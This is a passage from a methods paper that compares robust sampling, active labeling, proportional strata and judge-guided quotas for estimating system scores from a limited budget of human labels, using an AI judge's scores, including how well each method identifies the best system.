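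Robust sampling had a lower error than the uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but it had a lower error than proportional strata for only 4. A version of Zrnic and Candès's active method that never exceeds its budget had a lower error than proportional strata for 7. Robust sampling didn't beat the strata in any of the eight preference cases.

A difference in the number of labels doesn't explain this. Robust sampling controls only the expected number of labels, and it used more than 250 in about 48% of runs. Comparing each run with strata that used the same number of labels left the counts of 4 and 7 unchanged.

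The choice of estimator probably matters more. Robust sampling corrects the judge's raw scores at full weight, as plain PPI does, so any poorly calibrated score adds variance. The stratified mean uses only the order of the scores. The active method adjusts the judge's weight, but it still divides each correction by the item's chance of being labeled, which depends on the judge's probabilities.

Judge-guided quotas also did better than the active methods in most cases, with a lower error than the budget-capped method for 16 of the 19 systems and than robust sampling for 17. For RTR-2, 250 labels were worth about 525 plain ones with robust sampling, 556 with the capped method and 644 with judge-guided quotas. Robust sampling did better than the quotas only for the two reranked systems, where it limited the damage from misplaced confidence, as intended, but proportional strata did better still.

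Liu and colleagues tried combining active labeling with strata by choosing uncertain items within each stratum, using weights that keep the estimate unbiased. This gave small gains over random sampling within the strata in some cases and large losses in others.

### Picking the best system

Evaluators often want to know which system is best, and lower errors on individual scores don't guarantee a better choice. With 250 labels per system, judge-guided quotas lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but they identified the best system in 97.21% of the replays, compared with 99.07% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, the rates were 85.8% for judge-guided quotas and 89.9% for proportional quotas.

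The best system is RTR + reranking, with a true score of 71.4%, followed by RTR-10 with 65.5%. RTR + reranking is also one of the two systems whose scores became much noisier under judge-guided quotas, and more precise scores for much lower-ranked systems can't make up for that.

Comparisons also depend on whether the systems' errors are correlated. In these replays, every system's sample came from the same shuffled list of questions, so many questions were labeled for several systems at once. If a sample has too many easy questions, every system looks a little too good, and much of the error cancels in the differences. Judge-guided quotas weaken this effect because they differ between systems. They misordered 6.85% of all pairs of systems, compared with 6.68% for proportional quotas. When each system had its own independent sample, judge-guided quotas ordered slightly more pairs correctly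 than proportional ones, but they still picked the best system less often (96.0% against 98.0%).
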